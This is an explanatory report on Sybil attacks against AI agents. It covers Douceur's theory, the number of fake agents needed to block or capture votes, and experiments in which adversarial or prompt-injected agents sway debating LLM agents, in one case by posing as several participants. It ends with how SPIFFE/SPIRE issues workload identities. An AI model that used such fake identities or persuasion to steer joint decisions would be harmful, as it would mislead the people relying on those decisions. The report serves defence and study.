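# Sybil attacks on AI agents, and defences that combine SPIFFE workload identity with trust scores

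## What is a Sybil attack, and why is it hard to rule out?

In a Sybil attack, one party controls many identities that others take for separate participants, and uses them to influence a vote, a joint decision or a reputation system. The name comes from *Sybil*, a book about a woman diagnosed with dissociative identity disorder. Computer scientists first analysed the attack in networks where strangers store files on one another's machines. It now matters for AI agents too, because an agent is easy to create and even easier to copy, so someone can manipulate any process that counts agents by making more of them. One proposed defence pairs SPIFFE, an open standard that gives running software a cryptographic identity, with trust scores, numbers that summarise an agent's record.

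Suppose an operator registers four agents in a public directory of translation services. Three of them report that they hired the fourth and that it did good work. A buyer's purchasing agent looks up the fourth agent, finds three positive reports and no complaints, and sends it a contract and an advance payment. All four registrations are valid, and each report comes from the agent named on it, with no stolen passwords or forged signatures. The buyer's only mistake is treating the three reports as independent opinions, when one operator controls all the agents that filed them.

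*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2026), a study that Australia's Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, gives nearly the same example. Identities A to C report good dealings with identity D, and anyone who checks D's past receives a fabricated signal. The study also lists uses beyond fake reviews. An attacker can manufacture a consensus, or evade rules against collusion by making a single seller's pricing strategy look like the separate choices of many competitors. According to the study, the attack works on "any process that uses the number of agents as a signal".

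### Agents, identities and the people behind them

In this report, an AI agent is a large language model inside software that lets it plan a step, act through tools, observe the result and repeat. An agent instance is one running copy with its own working context, so ten copies started from the same files are ten instances. An agent's principal is the person or organisation that it acts for and that is accountable for it. An identity is anything that lets others recognise the same participant across messages, such as an account name or a cryptographic key. One principal can have many instances, and one instance can hold many identities, unless someone sets a limit and can enforce it.

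Consensus processes and reputation systems are especially exposed to Sybil attacks. In a consensus process, several participants settle on one answer by voting or by arguing until they agree. A reputation system collects reports about past conduct and shows them to anyone deciding whether to deal with a participant. Both assume that five separate judgments are worth more than one, which is reasonable unless all five come from the same person.

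### What the definition leaves out

Sybil attacks differ from impersonation, though writers on agent security often group the two. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026), a proposal for making autonomous agents accountable, uses "spoofing" for both an adversary that runs a swarm of individually valid identities and one that presents the credentials of a registered agent it does not control. Safer key storage and stricter login checks will stop an impersonator, which relies on someone else's credentials, but a stricter check on a Sybil attacker only confirms that its credentials are valid, because they are its own. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, was exposed to impersonation when it left its agents' access tokens open to outsiders, who could have used them to post under the names of other people's agents. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Lessons from Moltbook* attributes the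 problem to weak verification combined with mistakes in managing keys.

It is harder to say whether taking over other people's agents counts as a Sybil attack. Reid and colleagues treat it as a second route to one, in which the attacker compromises existing agents, for example by planting instructions in what they read, instead of registering new identities. The effect on a vote is the same, because one attacker controls many votes. But the compromised agents have real and different owners, so a check that matched every agent to its owner would not detect the attack. The defence is to secure the agents themselves. This is a good reason to use "Sybil attack" only for identities that belong to the attacker.

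It is also not a Sybil attack when many owners happen to run the same model. A thousand households might use the same shopping assistant and all switch electricity supplier on the same morning, with nobody directing them. It would still be misleading to count these as a thousand independent decisions. Reid and colleagues cite a comparison of more than 350 language models in which, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Copies of a single model should agree at least as often as those different models did. Even a perfect defence against Sybil attacks would not solve this problem, because the thousand households really are a thousand principals.

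A company can openly run a thousand agents that answer customers' questions under its name. This is ordinary business, as it is when a coding tool starts a team of worker agents to handle parts of a task in parallel. But if the same thousand agents each rate the company's new product on a site that averages ratings by account, the company has a thousand votes where it should have one. The harm arises because the site counts the agents as independent, and it can arise even if they don't hide who owns them. Whether a group of agents amounts to a Sybil attack therefore depends partly on how they are counted. If the site allowed one rating per owner, the thousand agents would give the company no extra influence.

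*Who is the 'I' in AI?* also lists creating many agents as a way to exhaust a service's storage and bandwidth until other users cannot get in. A service that limits each agent to a hundred requests an hour is counting agents, though less visibly than a poll does, so a party with a thousand agents can make a hundred thousand requests an hour.

### Douceur's result

In *The Sybil Attack* (2002), John Douceur of Microsoft Research asked whether participants who start as strangers can ever establish that they are distinct. His colleague Brian Zill suggested the attack's name. Douceur's practical concern was networks that store copies of a file on several machines so that the file survives if one machine fails. If a single machine poses as three of them, the three copies it holds protect the file no better than one.

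The model in the paper favours the defender. Every message reaches every participant within a fixed time, and nobody can jam the network. All participants have enough computing power to use public-key cryptography but not enough to break it. Correct participants follow the rules and present one identity each. Faulty participants, also called Byzantine, may do anything their resources allow, including presenting several identities. Participants communicate only through a shared broadcast medium. Douceur excluded private cables between them because a physical link would itself be a kind of identification supplied from outside. An attacker has less freedom in this model than on a real network, so anything it can do in the model it can also do in practice.

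An identity in this model can be as simple as the hash, a short digital fingerprint, of a public key. Only the holder of the matching private key can use the identity, which prevents impersonation. But one party can still hold many identities, because anyone can generate thousands of key pairs.

A participant can learn about strangers from a trusted agency, from its own checks, or from other participants' reports. Douceur examined systems with no trusted agency, where participants have only the other two sources.

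#### Checking strangers directly

The only direct way for two strangers to demonstrate that they are two is to do something together that one could not do alone. Douceur described three such tests. The checker can broadcast a request and accept only the replies that arrive within a short interval, which strains an attacker's bandwidth. It can send each identity a large block of unique data that will not compress, and keep small excerpts in order to verify that all the identities are storing their blocks at the same time. Or it can set each identity a puzzle. The checker picks a large random value *y*, and the identity must find values *x* and *z* such that

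hash(*x* | *y* | *z*) ends in *n* binary zeros,

where the bars stand for joining the values end to end. With a good hash function there is no shortcut, only trial and error, and the expected work is proportional to 2^(*n*−1). Each additional zero doubles it. Verifying an answer takes a single hash.

All three tests have the same limit. If an attacker has ρ times the resources of the weakest participant the system will admit, the attacker can present ρ identities, rounded down to a whole number. This is because that many of the weakest participants could pass the test simultaneously, and the attacker has at least their combined resources.

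Even this bound holds only if the checker tests all identities at once. Otherwise the attacker can pass one test, free its resources and reuse them for the next identity, so there is no limit on how many identities it can create.

Suppose the weakest admissible machine needs the full minute allowed to solve the puzzle, and 100 honest participants hold one identity each. If everyone takes the test in the same minute, an attacker with 50 times the minimum computing power passes 50 times and holds 50 of the 150 identities, or a third. If newcomers take the test whenever they arrive, the attacker gains another 50 identities every minute. After an hour it holds 3,000, about 97% of the total. Even a machine with the minimum computing power would gain 60 an hour. Making the puzzle ten times harder within the same minute would cut the number of identities the attacker gains in a simultaneous test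 from 50 to 5, but it would also exclude every honest participant with less than ten times the old minimum computing power.

Storage is a partial exception, because a checker can continue the test indefinitely by asking for new excerpts of the stored data, and can expel any identity that fails. But the test must fill most of a participant's disk to be effective, which leaves little room for the work the participant joined to do. Douceur suggested making the test data useful, for instance by sending each participant valuable files encrypted with a different key.

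#### Letting accepted identities vouch for others

No participant in a large network can test everybody, so a participant might accept a newcomer once *q* established identities vouch for it. Douceur showed that a group of faulty participants can then introduce unlimited counterfeit identities if the group has at least *q* members, or if its combined resources match those of *q* plus the group's own number of minimally capable participants. If *q* is 5, the attacker from the example needs the resources of six minimal machines and has those of fifty. It passes five direct tests, and those five identities can then vouch for any number of others. Requiring 51 vouchers would prevent this as long as all the tests were simultaneous, but two attackers of the same size would still defeat the rule.

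An attacker can also exploit honest participants running their tests at different times. Even with minimal resources, it can split them into groups of *q* and show a different identity to each group in turn, and each group will honestly vouch for the identity it tested. With 1,000 honest participants and *q* at 5, there are 200 groups, so a single weak machine can obtain 200 identities. By Douceur's formula, a system that tolerates a fraction φ of faulty identities tolerates only a fraction φ/*g* of faulty participants, where *g* is the number of identities each can obtain. If *g* is 200, a design that tolerates one bad identity in three tolerates only about one bad participant in 600.

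The obvious solution is for all participants to test each other at the same time, but then each honest participant must answer many challenges at once. Douceur's puzzles allow this. A participant can join all the puzzle values it receives into one string, search for an ending that gives the required zeros, and send every checker the same string, split at a different place. This is why the puzzle allows both a prefix *x* and a suffix *z*. An attacker could solve the puzzles for all its false identities in the same way, but a checker that had set several of those puzzles would notice identical strings coming back from supposedly different participants. Storage challenges can't be combined like this, because a disk filled with one checker's data has no room for another's.

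#### How far the conclusion reaches

Douceur concluded that a system without an identification authority can rely on tests and vouching only if all participants have nearly identical resources, they all validate every identity simultaneously, and the number of vouchers required exceeds the number of failures in the whole system. Douceur supported these conditions with mathematical lemmas, but claimed without proof that no large network can meet them. The claim is very plausible, because the resources of an assistant on a phone and a rented data centre differ by far more than a factor of 50, and nobody can get everyone on the internet to take a test at the same minute. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* sorted 90 later papers into about eleven approaches and found no general solution. The most common proposal was still some form of resource test.

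Sybil attacks are also well documented in practice. Between 2017 and 2021, one operator, labelled KAX17 by researchers, ran more than 900 servers in Tor, a network that hides its users' traffic by passing it through several volunteers' machines. Tor's protection depends on those machines having different owners.

### A gatekeeper or a price

Douceur's result applies to systems with no central authority, so adding one remains a possible defence. He specified that the authority must vouch for a one-to-one correspondence between participants and identities. An authority that issues certificates to anyone, as often as they ask, makes identities hard to forge but doesn't limit how many one party can hold. Proof of personhood tries to impose that limit by issuing only one credential per person.

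Some systems rely on a gatekeeper implicitly. Douceur's example was CFS, a cooperative storage system that derived each machine's identity partly from its internet address, and so relied on the bodies that allocate addresses. A privacy feature then under discussion for the next version of the internet protocol would have removed much of that protection, although it was not designed with CFS in mind. Similarly, an agent directory that requires a telephone number or a credit card relies on telephone companies and banks to limit how many identities one person can obtain, and that limit is only as reliable as their reasons for maintaining it.

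The other way to limit Sybil attacks is to make each identity tie up something the attacker cannot reuse, such as money on deposit or disk space that is permanently tested. The number of false identities is then limited to the attacker's resources divided by the amount each identity requires. The attack remains possible, but it may stop being worthwhile. Bitcoin does not count participants at all. Influence over its ledger depends on computing work, so an attacker gains nothing by splitting their machines among a thousand names, but someone with fifty times the computing power has fifty times the influence. Whether that is acceptable depends on the system's purpose, and it suits a payment ledger better than a panel of reviewers.

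### What changes when the participants are AI agents

Douceur opened the paper with a line from Judith Donath, a scholar of online communities, that one can have "as many electronic personas as one has time and energy to create". Time and energy used to limit the number of convincing personas. Generating a key pair was always easy, but a person had to hold each persona's conversations, answer follow-up questions and build up months of plausible history, so sellers of fake reviews hired crowds of people to write them. A language model now does that work, and each additional persona takes no more effort than the one before.

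Deterrents that work on people are also weaker against agents. Reid and colleagues point out that agent identities are transient and that dismissal and liability have no effect on an agent. An agent with a bad record can return under a new name, which is known as whitewashing. Attackers are also harder to spot because it is now normal for legitimate users to run many agents. On Moltbook, security researchers traced more than 1.5 million agents to about 17,000 human owners. That ratio alone does not show how many of the owners were trying to deceive anyone.

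Language models also tend to move towards whatever view appears to be in the majority, which Reid and colleagues attribute to training that rewards agreeableness. A crowd of false agents may therefore persuade the honest ones as well as outvote them.

*AI Agent Traps*, by Franklin, Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind, sorts ways to mislead agents into six classes by what they target: perception, reasoning, memory, action, the dynamics among many agents, and the human overseer. Sybil attacks belong to the class that targets many agents, called "systemic" traps, and are described as using fabricated pseudonymous identities to gain disproportionate influence over collective decisions. Franklin and colleagues regard the systemic class as more theoretical than, say, hidden instructions on web pages, and expect it to emerge as economies of agents grow. The published evidence on agents fits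 that view, though the technique itself is old, as KAX17 shows. The systemic class also includes attacks other than Sybil attacks. Security Boulevard's *The Web Is Full of Traps* (2026) gives the example of a single fabricated financial report that causes many independent trading agents to sell at once, whereas a Sybil attacker makes identities under one party's control look independent.

### Where the problem bites

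How much an organisation needs to worry about Sybil attacks depends on whose agents its own agents interact with. Reid and colleagues divide deployments into three settings by the least governance that any two interacting agents share.

Under singular governance, one organisation runs every agent, as with an insurer whose agents pass claims along an internal pipeline. The insurer starts the agents, issues their identities and can look up how many there are, so it is the central authority that the strangers in Douceur's argument lacked. It can still mistake ten copies of one model for ten independent opinions, or lose track of helper agents that keep running after their supervisor has stopped, but no outsider can add voters. It is dangerous to assume that one organisation governs every agent when it does not. Once a customer sends an agent to the insurer's help desk, the system includes an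 agent that the insurer does not govern.

Under federated governance, several organisations deploy agents into a shared environment and accept common rules. In a 2025 trial run by Swift, the interbank messaging network, 13 banks improved their fraud detection by sharing patterns but not customer data. If agents did this work and voted on which patterns to adopt, the members could count votes by bank, so that a bank would gain no influence by running more agents. This defence works only if the group knows which member each agent belongs to and does not admit the same owner twice under different company names. Reid and colleagues recommend a shared identity system for this setting, in which any counterparty can verify the principal behind an agent. They also note that a reputation mechanism is of little use if agents can return under new identities.

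Reid and colleagues locate the Sybil attack in open environments, which have no common governing body. An agent on the open internet meets counterparties that nobody vouches for. Commercial platforms can issue identities to their own agents, but people who run agents on their own machines have no comparable issuer, and platforms have little reason to serve agents they do not control. A reputation pool made up of agents' reports about one another is also a target, because the agents it is meant to rate can contribute to it. Reid and colleagues advise organisations to treat every counterparty in this setting as untrusted. As of August 2026, they knew of no reputation system in use that met the requirements for resisting false identities.

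Advocates of a similar service for agents cite Let's Encrypt, a free, automated service that issues the certificates behind secure websites and helped make encryption nearly universal on the web. An equivalent for agents would be useful because a large share of them carry no identity that a stranger can verify. However, Let's Encrypt certifies that an applicant controls a domain name, so a person who buys a thousand domain names can get a certificate for each of them.

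## How many fake agents does it take to sway a joint decision?

An attacker who holds a thousand certificates rarely needs all of them to sway a vote. The number of fake agents needed depends on how many honest agents take part and on the quorum, the share of votes that a decision needs. When the voters are language-model agents, it also depends on how easily the honest ones change their answers.

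### Counting votes

Suppose *h* honest agents and *s* fake ones cast one vote each, and the honest agents all vote the same way. The attacker can block the group if the honest agents cannot pass a proposal without fake votes. The attacker can capture the group if the fake votes alone can pass a proposal.

Under a simple majority rule, a proposal needs more than half of the *h* + *s* votes. The fakes have that many when *s* > (*h* + *s*)/2, which simplifies to *s* > *h*. When *s* = *h*, neither side has a majority, so the fakes can block a proposal but not pass one without honest votes.

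If a proposal needs more than two thirds of the votes, *h* honest agents can pass it without the votes of *s* fake agents only if *h* > 2(*h* + *s*)/3, which simplifies to *h* > 2*s*. The fakes can therefore block proposals once *s* reaches *h*/2. They can pass proposals on their own once *s* > 2(*h* + *s*)/3, which simplifies to *s* > 2*h*.

| A decision needs | Fakes can block when | Fakes can capture when | With 8 honest agents |
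|---|---|---|---|
| more than half of the votes | *s* ≥ *h* | *s* > *h* | 8 to block, 9 to capture |
| more than two thirds | *s* ≥ *h*/2 | *s* > 2*h* | 4 to block, 17 to capture |
| more than nine tenths | *s* ≥ *h*/9 | *s* > 9*h* | 1 to block, 73 to capture |

A stricter quorum makes it harder for fake agents to force a decision through but easier for them to block one, and no quorum size makes both hard. A blocked vote is tolerable when agents jointly approve payments, since the money stays where it is, but not when they must agree before disconnecting a hacked server, because an intruder gains from every delay.

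An attacker needs fewer fake agents when the honest agents disagree. If eight honest agents split five to three under majority rule, three fakes that join the smaller side give it six votes out of eleven.

These calculations also assume that everyone sees the same votes. A Byzantine agent may tell one peer that it votes yes and another that it votes no, leaving honest agents with different results. *MAD-Spear* (Cui and Du, 2025), a study of attacks on debating agents, gives the classical condition for reaching agreement despite this as *n* ≥ 3*f* + 1, where *n* is the number of members and *f* the number of Byzantine ones.

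The factor of three arises because participants can't tell why a member is silent. Up to *f* members may never reply, so each participant must be ready to act on *n* − *f* replies. But the silent members may be honest and have slow connections, in which case all *f* Byzantine members are among those who replied. The remaining *n* − 2*f* honest replies must still outnumber the *f* false ones, which requires *n* > 3*f*. With eight honest agents, the condition holds for three Byzantine agents and fails for four, which is also the number that can block a two-thirds vote. Protocols with signed messages and guaranteed delivery times can work with a smaller honest share.

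### Why the thresholds need a fixed membership

These formulas require a list of members. With eleven members, the classical condition allows three Byzantine ones, and a two-thirds rule requires eight votes. Three is a reasonable allowance if the members are servers that an attacker would have to break into one at a time. The limit gives little protection if anyone can join, because the attacker then chooses *f*, the number of Byzantine members.

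Recruiting more honest agents does not help much, because under majority rule each one raises the number of fakes needed by only one, and the attacker can register another. Keeping the quorum at eight votes while the group grows is worse, because once eight fakes have joined eight honest agents, each side has enough votes to approve a decision that contradicts the other's.

The differences between 4, 9 and 17 therefore matter only if identities are scarce. All three numbers are small to someone who can generate keys without limit. Douceur's theorem explains why strangers cannot reliably work out on their own how many of them there are, so a voting threshold needs something outside the vote to control who can vote.

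### When fakes persuade honest agents

Language-model agents often discuss a question before they decide it, so fake agents can change honest votes as well as add their own. If a share *c* of the *h* honest agents adopts the attacker's answer, *s* fakes win a simple majority when *s* > *h*(1 − 2*c*), and a two-thirds vote when *s* > *h*(2 − 3*c*). With eight honest agents and a quarter of them persuaded, the attacker needs 5 fakes instead of 9 for a majority, and 11 instead of 17 for two thirds. If half are persuaded, one fake is enough for a majority.

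Estimates of *c* vary widely. The highest come from *Believed but Not Said* (Huang, Zou and colleagues, 2026), in which ten agents discussed a factual question, such as who wrote the novel *The Kraken Wakes*, for 16 rounds. Depending on the run, an attacker controlled none, one or three of the agents and had them keep arguing for the same wrong answer. After every round, the experimenters privately asked each honest agent for its answer. Across six models and three sets of questions, 0.6% of honest agents finished with the false answer when there was no attacker, 44.8% with one attacking agent and 60.5% with three.

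Huang and colleagues did not hold a vote, but their averages suggest how one would have gone. With only their own votes, three fakes among ten agents could not block a two-thirds decision, and it would take 15 fakes to force one against seven honest agents. But with 60.5% of the seven honest agents converted, the false answer would have had about 7.2 of the ten votes, more than two thirds. The single attacker would have ended with about five.

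The first attacking agent caused most of the harm, and adding honest agents gave little protection. When Huang and colleagues paired one attacker with one honest agent, the honest agent ended on the false answer 45.6% of the time. On the same questions, the rate in a group of ten with one attacker was 39.3%, not a statistically significant difference. Honest agents that adopted the false answer helped spread it. With three attackers, an honest agent that had not yet switched had a 9% chance of switching in a given round if no other honest agent had switched, and 66% if five or more had.

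These agents were also hard to monitor. With three attackers, honest agents gave the false answer privately in 51.6% of their turns but endorsed it in the discussion in only 19.7%, so an operator reading the transcript would have seen a group that was still mostly undecided.

Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, found much less conformity. They measured how often a model gave up its own answer after seeing seven peers all give the same wrong one. Across 12 open-weight models and nine tasks, models switched 13.3% of the time on average, and 6.7% of the time when they reasoned step by step first. If those rates held in a group with eight honest agents, an attacker would need six or seven fakes to win a majority, somewhat fewer than the nine needed if no honest agent switched.

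The difference probably comes from what the honest agents could check. Many of Soffer and colleagues' tasks were problems a model can solve by itself, such as logic puzzles, and the peers did not argue their case over many rounds. Huang and colleagues tested agents on facts that they had to recall and could not look up. Fake agents should therefore be more persuasive about things an honest agent cannot verify, which usually include a stranger's past conduct.

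An attacker can also choose how its agents present themselves. Soffer and colleagues assigned models to a "blue" or a "green" group without explaining what the colours meant. The models followed a wrong majority 16.4% of the time when the majority was from their own group and 4.2% when it was from the other. Step-by-step reasoning removed most of this effect.

Cui and Du tested the effect of invented participants on a debate system in which four agents answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own. The attacker controlled one agent through instructions hidden in material it read, and made its message look like messages from several agents that all supported a wrong answer. Two invented agents were enough to reduce accuracy from 100% to 26.67% on one set of arithmetic problems and from 86.67% to 46.67% on a set of questions about logical fallacies. Even if the compromised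 agent counts as a fake, the three fakes did not outnumber the three honest agents.

These figures probably overstate the effect of the invented agents. The compromised agent ran on the stronger of the group's two models, so the other agents also lost their best source of correct answers. The compromised agent also described the invented agents as highly confident and widely respected. In a further test where all the agents ran on the same model, accuracy on fallacy questions fell from 94% to 78%. That is still a large effect for one agent to have without registering any new ones. Labelling each message with its verified sender would prevent this version of the attack, but would not stop an attacker that had properly registered the extra agents.

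Groups can limit persuasion by voting before they talk. *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026) studied panels of AI judges that vote, debate and vote again. It reports that only 25% of items received a unanimous verdict before debate, and that a single round of debate eliminated the disagreement. Sealed first votes would preserve that disagreement and limit an attacker to the votes it can cast itself. Mixing models may also help. In *Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers* (2026), adding an honest agent from a different model family reduced the harm from an adversary in every setting tested.

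### Bad agents in a fixed group

In most experiments on Byzantine language-model agents, the experimenters choose the group's members and make some of them misbehave, without using false identities. This shows how much damage a given number of bad agents can do, but not whether an attacker could get that many admitted. Huang and colleagues' study is a partial exception because one attacker's agents posed as separate participants, but the group was fixed at ten members and the attacker could not add more.

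Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Can AI Agents Agree?*, explicitly excluded forged identities from their experiments. Groups of agents had to agree on a number between 0 and 50, with nothing at stake in which number they chose. Each honest agent began with a random number. In every round, all agents announced a number and a reason, then voted on whether to stop. A game ended when at least two thirds of the agents voted to stop, and failed if they had not done so after 50 rounds. It succeeded only if all honest agents held the same number and at least one of them had started with it.

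Berdoz and colleagues placed one to four Byzantine agents alongside eight honest ones running Qwen3-14B, a small open-weight model, and ran 25 games for each number of Byzantine agents. One Byzantine agent was enough to make the success rate collapse. Most of the failed games ran out of time, and few ended with an invalid result.

Blocked votes cannot explain these failures. Even with four Byzantine agents, the eight honest ones made up exactly two thirds of the group, so under a rule of "at least" two thirds they could have ended any of the games on their own. The problem must have arisen earlier, when they were trying to converge on a number or to recognise that they had.

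The agents often failed to agree even without an adversary. Groups of Qwen3-14B agents with no Byzantine members succeeded in 67.4% of games, and groups of the smaller Qwen3-8B in 15.8%. Mentioning in the instructions that Byzantine agents might be present reduced the larger model's success rate from 75.4% to 59.1%. Much stronger models now exist and may do better. The Byzantine agents were also trying to prevent agreement, so the rarity of corrupted results is weak evidence of how well an attacker could steer the group to a particular number.

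Fakes can also win without a majority or persuasion if the voting rule gives them extra weight. Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, tested an earlier method in which agents favour the answers reported with the most confidence. They grouped four honest agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a far more capable model, with three adversaries that always claimed complete confidence. The honest agents initially answered every problem in a mathematics competition set correctly, but after six rounds of exchanging answers with this method, their accuracy was 10%.

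In Lee and colleagues' alternative, each agent scores its peers' answers itself, discards up to *F* of those it rates below its own, revises its answer in light of the rest, and repeats. With *F* set to 3, the same honest agents finished at 93%. The method depends on agents recognising a good answer, which is easier in mathematics than in judging a stranger's reliability. *F* must also be at least the number of bad agents any one agent hears from, and a Sybil attacker can exceed any *F* the designer chooses by connecting more identities.

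Jo and Park (2025), in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents*, propose DecentLLMs, a system in which some agents write answers and others score them. The system combines the score sheets by taking their geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all of them, and selects the answer with the highest combined score. It got 71 of 100 exam questions right, compared with 64 when one leader's answer needed a two-thirds quorum and 50 when it needed only a majority.

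Those three numbers show that picking the best of several answers beats accepting the first one that is good enough. They do not measure resistance to attack. Jo and Park assumed that the leader proposed a mediocre answer, about a third of the way down the ranking for the two-thirds rule and halfway down for the majority rule. Answers at those positions can still pass because agents with worse answers vote for them.

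In a separate test that did include Byzantine agents, eight honest evaluators scored ten answers to one question, and Jo and Park added evaluators that gave full marks to a bad answer and zero to all the others. The system chose a correct answer with six of these added evaluators but failed with seven. The seven were outnumbered, but they submitted identical scores while the honest evaluators disagreed among themselves. Jo and Park acknowledge that widely varying honest scores make the geometric median easier to manipulate. One question is too few to treat seven as a general threshold, though a coordinated minority is likely to often have an advantage over a scattered majority.

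### Honest agents that fail together

The case for voting rests on a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. If each voter is right more often than not and errs independently of the others, a majority becomes more reliable as the group grows. A voter who is right 80% of the time is wrong on one question in five, but a majority of nine such voters is wrong on about one in fifty, because at least five of them would have to be wrong on the same question. If all nine always make the same mistakes, the majority is no better than a single voter.

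A standard formula converts correlated votes into an equivalent number of independent ones:

effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*),

where *k* is the number of voters and *r* is the average correlation between their errors. As *k* grows the result approaches 1/*r*, so at a correlation of 0.1 even a thousand voters are worth only about ten, as *Odds Law* (2026) points out.

Language models' errors are much more correlated than that. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation between their errors was 0.391, which makes the nine worth 2.18 independent votes. The panel was right on 72.0% of questions, compared with 71.8% for its best member and about 94% for a simulated panel with the same error rates but independent errors. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the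 time.

Adding weaker voters can make a joint decision worse. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 answered correctly, but the models that were wrong on a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

Copies of one model act almost like a single voter. In *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, Li and Hai (2026) collected 174,384 votes from 28 models on tasks such as fact-checking and code review. Under their statistical model, the median correlation between repeated runs of the same AI model was 1.00. Similarly, in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), 30 numerical estimates from one model were equivalent to about 1.1 independent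 ones.

Copies of the same model are likely to make the same errors even if each copy has a different owner, as with the households that share a shopping assistant. Suppose eight freight companies each send an agent to vote on whether a shipping document is genuine, and all eight agents run on the same model. A forgery that fools one agent will probably fool the others, so the forger needs no fake agents. Giving the agents different instructions, tools and records could help, but only if those differences affect the errors they make.

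Using different models helps, though less than one might hope. Li and Hai put the correlation between open-weight models from different families at about 0.6. Their formula for the error rate that remains however many voters a group adds is

Φ(−Φ⁻¹(*p*)/√ρ),

where *p* is the accuracy of each voter, ρ is the correlation in their statistical model and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For voters who are right 80% of the time and a ρ of 0.6, the limit is about 14%. An unlimited number of voters would thus remove less than a third of a single voter's errors.

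Researchers disagree about whether models from the same developer are especially alike. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors are substantially more correlated between models that share a developer or base architecture, and also between more accurate models. Li and Hai found no clear effect of family after controlling for capability and task, and the study of numerical estimates found no clear effect either. A group that wants independent votes should therefore measure how often its agents err together rather than count how many developers they come from.

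Agents can also fail together because they rely on the same evidence. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (Bara, 2026) calls a report an "epistemic Sybil" if it adds no information to those already received, even if a separate, honest agent wrote it. In one experiment, language-model agents produced between 1 and 32 reports from a single source, and a program combined them as if they were independent to estimate a range for the true value. The range contained the true value 94.0% of the time with one report, but only 26.3% of the time with 32, because each repetition narrowed the range without making the estimate more accurate.

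To tell whether reports share a source, a group needs a record of where each agent got its information. Removing similar reports does not solve the problem, because agents can describe one document in different words and independent witnesses can write nearly the same sentence. Bara tested a filter that grouped similar reports and found that it responded strongly to changes in wording but barely to a fourfold change in the number of underlying sources.

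## What does a SPIFFE identity prove, and how is it issued?

A list of voters is of little use unless the group can tell which program cast each vote. SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework For Everyone) gives running programs names that they can prove to one another. Its specifications call these programs workloads. Most of their examples are databases and web services, but an AI agent is also a running program and can get an identity the same way. SPIFFE is a graduated project of the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, which hosts much of the open-source software behind cloud services.

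A SPIFFE ID looks like a web address, for example `spiffe://insurer.example/claims/reader`. Here, `insurer.example` names the trust domain, the set of identities issued under one administrator's root keys. The rest, `/claims/reader`, is a path, and SPIFFE's core specification leaves its meaning to the administrator.

Anyone can type such a name, so a workload proves that a name is its own with a SPIFFE Verifiable Identity Document (SVID), which contains the name and a signature from the trust domain's authority. An SVID is usually a certificate, a signed statement that a particular public key belongs to a particular name. The matching private key is secret, and its holder can use it to create signatures that anyone can check with the public key.

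### From registration to the first request

In SPIRE, the reference software for SPIFFE, a SPIRE server signs the SVIDs for a trust domain, and a helper program on each machine hands them to workloads. The helper is called a SPIRE agent, but it is unrelated to AI agents.

Suppose an insurer runs an AI agent, the claims reader, that reads incoming claims and looks up each customer's policy. It runs in a Docker container, a package that holds a program and the files it needs, on a server rented from Amazon Web Services (AWS). Before it can get an identity, an administrator creates a registration entry on the SPIRE server. SPIFFE's *Registering workloads* lists three parts of an entry, which for the claims reader might be:

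| Part of the entry | Value for the claims reader | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| SPIFFE ID | `spiffe://insurer.example/claims/reader` | the name to issue |
| Selectors | user ID 1001 and the digest of the approved container image | properties the process must have |
| Parent ID | `spiffe://insurer.example/claims-hosts` | the machines it may run on |

A process must match every selector in the entry. The digest is a short fingerprint computed from the image's configuration, so it changes when the image changes. A version label would be weaker because someone can move it to a different image. A reviewer of Souto's proposed change to SPIRE's documentation, *Update plugin_agent_workloadattestor_docker.md*, pointed out that the Docker image selector should be a digest, not a label. On Kubernetes, a system for running many containers, the entry could also require a particular service account, the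 account a program runs under.

The identity is only as specific as these rules. One of SPIFFE's example entries accepts any process in a certain Unix group on the right machines, so anyone who can start such a process can obtain the identity. A rule that requires a specific image digest is much stricter, but the administrator has to update the entry with every new release.

Next, the SPIRE server checks the machine's identity. SPIFFE's *SPIRE Concepts* describes this process on AWS. When the SPIRE agent starts, it gets an identity document for the machine from AWS and sends it to the SPIRE server. The server checks with AWS that the document is valid and can look up further details, such as the insurer's labels for the machine. It then issues the SPIRE agent its own SVID. A "claims" label could qualify the insurer's machine for the parent ID in the table. Outside a cloud service, the machine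 can prove its identity with a key in a security chip or a single-use token that an administrator generates.

The SPIRE agent then downloads the registration entries for workloads that may run on its machine. It creates their private keys, has the server sign their certificates and stores them, so the claims reader's certificate is normally ready before it requests one. Because the server sends only the entries meant for that machine, an intruder who takes over the machine can steal the identities assigned there but not the insurer's other identities.

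When the claims reader starts, it requests its identity through a local connection called the Workload API. SPIFFE's specification doesn't allow the API to require a password or key, so the insurer doesn't have to put a first secret in every program. The SPIRE agent uses the operating system to identify the calling process and looks up its user ID and container image. If these match the entry, the agent returns the certificate, the private key and the public keys needed to check other workloads, but it returns none of these to a process that matches no entry.

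By default the certificate is valid for one hour, according to SPIFFE's *SPIRE Server Configuration Reference*, and the SPIRE agent replaces it halfway through. The claims reader therefore gets a new certificate automatically about every 30 minutes. Short lifetimes limit how long a thief can use a stolen key, but they also mean that workloads lose their identities if the SPIRE server is down for long. SPIFFE's *SPIRE Agent Configuration Reference* describes a setting that helps systems survive such outages. It must be set to at least 24 hours, and certificates must last at least 12 hours longer than the setting. Certificates therefore have to last at least 36 hours, and a thief could use a stolen key for much of that time.

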